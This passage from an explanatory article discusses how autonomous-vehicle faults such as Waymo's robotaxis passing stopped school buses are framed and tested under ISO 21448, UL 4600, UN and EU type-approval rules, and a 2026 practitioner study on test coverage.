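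A tester who already knows the cause can test for the fault much more effectively, for example by placing another bus behind the waiting car so that the car seems to be blocking that bus. The tester can then rerun the scenario before every software release to catch the fault if it returns, but this does not reveal faults that are still unknown.

### ISO 21448 and UL 4600

ISO 21448 (2022) defines terms for describing failures like Waymo's. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in the system, and a triggering condition is the circumstance in a scenario that exposes it. Together they can produce hazardous behaviour, which leads to harm only if someone is in the way and nobody can prevent the collision.

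| Term in ISO 21448 | Waymo's main explanation in those terms |
|---|---|
| functional insufficiency | faulty predictions, and a rule that put clearing the way above waiting |
| triggering condition | the car is waiting for a school bus and appears to block a priority vehicle |
| hazardous behaviour | the car drives past while the stop arm is out |
| harm | a child is injured (Waymo reported no such case) |

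The standard also sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Waymo's engineers appear to have learned of this one in October 2025, within six weeks of the first known incident on public roads. Developers need searches, random tests and road data to find the unknown ones.

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for autonomous vehicles, first published in 2020. Koopman led the work on the original draft. The standard requires a safety case, which is a written argument that the car is safe enough for its intended use, with evidence for each claim. The developer has to justify the choice of tests, including any reliance on simulation, and keep checking the claims once cars are in use. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a list of road tests.

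A safety case might include the claim that the car never passes a school bus with its stop arm extended. Each violation would then contradict that claim, even if the road was otherwise empty. A developer who tracked only injuries would not learn that the claim was false until someone was hurt.

### UN and EU rules on virtual tests

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall if it later finds a safety defect. In the EU and other places that use type approval, an authority has to approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. Type-approval rules therefore have to specify when the authority may accept a simulation as evidence.

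UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorway-like roads, so it would not apply to a robotaxi at a school bus stop. It allows manufacturers to use simulation to support their safety argument, particularly for situations that are hard to create on a track. Manufacturers have to show what the simulator can represent, that it is valid for the scenario being tested, and how its results compare with physical tests.

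EU Regulation 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022, is closer to Waymo's case because it covers fully automated vehicles, including driverless shuttles and taxis. It requires them to obey the traffic rules where they operate, so illegally passing a bus would count against approval even without a crash. It also has a section on the credibility of virtual tests, which asks about five properties:

- **Capability:** what the simulator can model, and the risks of relying on it.
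- **Accuracy:** how closely its results match real data.
- **Correctness:** whether its data and algorithms are sound.
- **Usability:** what training and experience its users need.
- **Fitness for purpose:** whether it suits the vehicle and the conditions in which the vehicle will drive.

These questions address the problems found in the realism experiments, such as simulated sensor data that are too clean. But a simulator could meet all five requirements without ever simulating a stopped school bus. The EU regulation addresses that separately by requiring a minimum set of scenarios, plus others relevant to where the vehicle will operate.

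A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems, drafted for a vote in June 2026, would require tests, a safety case, an audited safety management system and manufacturers' reports on how their vehicles perform in use. These reports matter most for a fault like Waymo's, which came with a software release to cars already on the road.

### What engineers at one carmaker worry about

Proof that the tests cover enough scenarios is also an unsolved problem in industry. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, worked with 21 practitioners at one established car company. Four of them proposed 12 questions about testing automated driving, and a group of five rated the questions from 1 to 5. These are some of the results:

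| Question | Average rating |
|---|---|
| how to argue that tests of an end-to-end system are complete | 4.4 |
| how the car's design affects the way to test it | 4.4 |
| how to establish that a simulator is credible | 4.2 |
| how to reuse safety evidence after software updates | 3.8 |
| how to cover enough scenarios, including rare ones | 2.8 |

With five raters, one person choosing a score one point higher can produce a difference of 0.2, so the order of the top three means little. The low rating for scenario coverage does not mean the company had solved it. When Song and colleagues later presented research on the subject, practitioners said they still struggled to set coverage targets and work out how much coverage was achievable.

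Of the 17 relevant papers Song and colleagues found, 16 were about generating critical scenarios and only one was about whether a set of tests is complete. The practitioners considered most of the methods promising and already used some similar ones. They also recognised one perception problem from their own work, in which the colour of people's clothes could make the software partly or completely miss pedestrians.

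Their main doubts were about realism and the effort of adding complicated tools to their existing ones. Many of the company's scenarios were recordings that engineers could not freely search or change, so they could not yet run some of the proposed searches at scale. A method that compares two software versions and looks for new rule violations seemed suitable for testing updates. Such a comparison could be useful for changes like Waymo's August release, if the rules included school buses.

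The practitioners gave low priority to a method that looks for deadlocks, in which several automated cars block one another, because they considered deadlocks less critical than collisions. Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking other vehicles, and that feature caused its cars to pass the stopped school buses.
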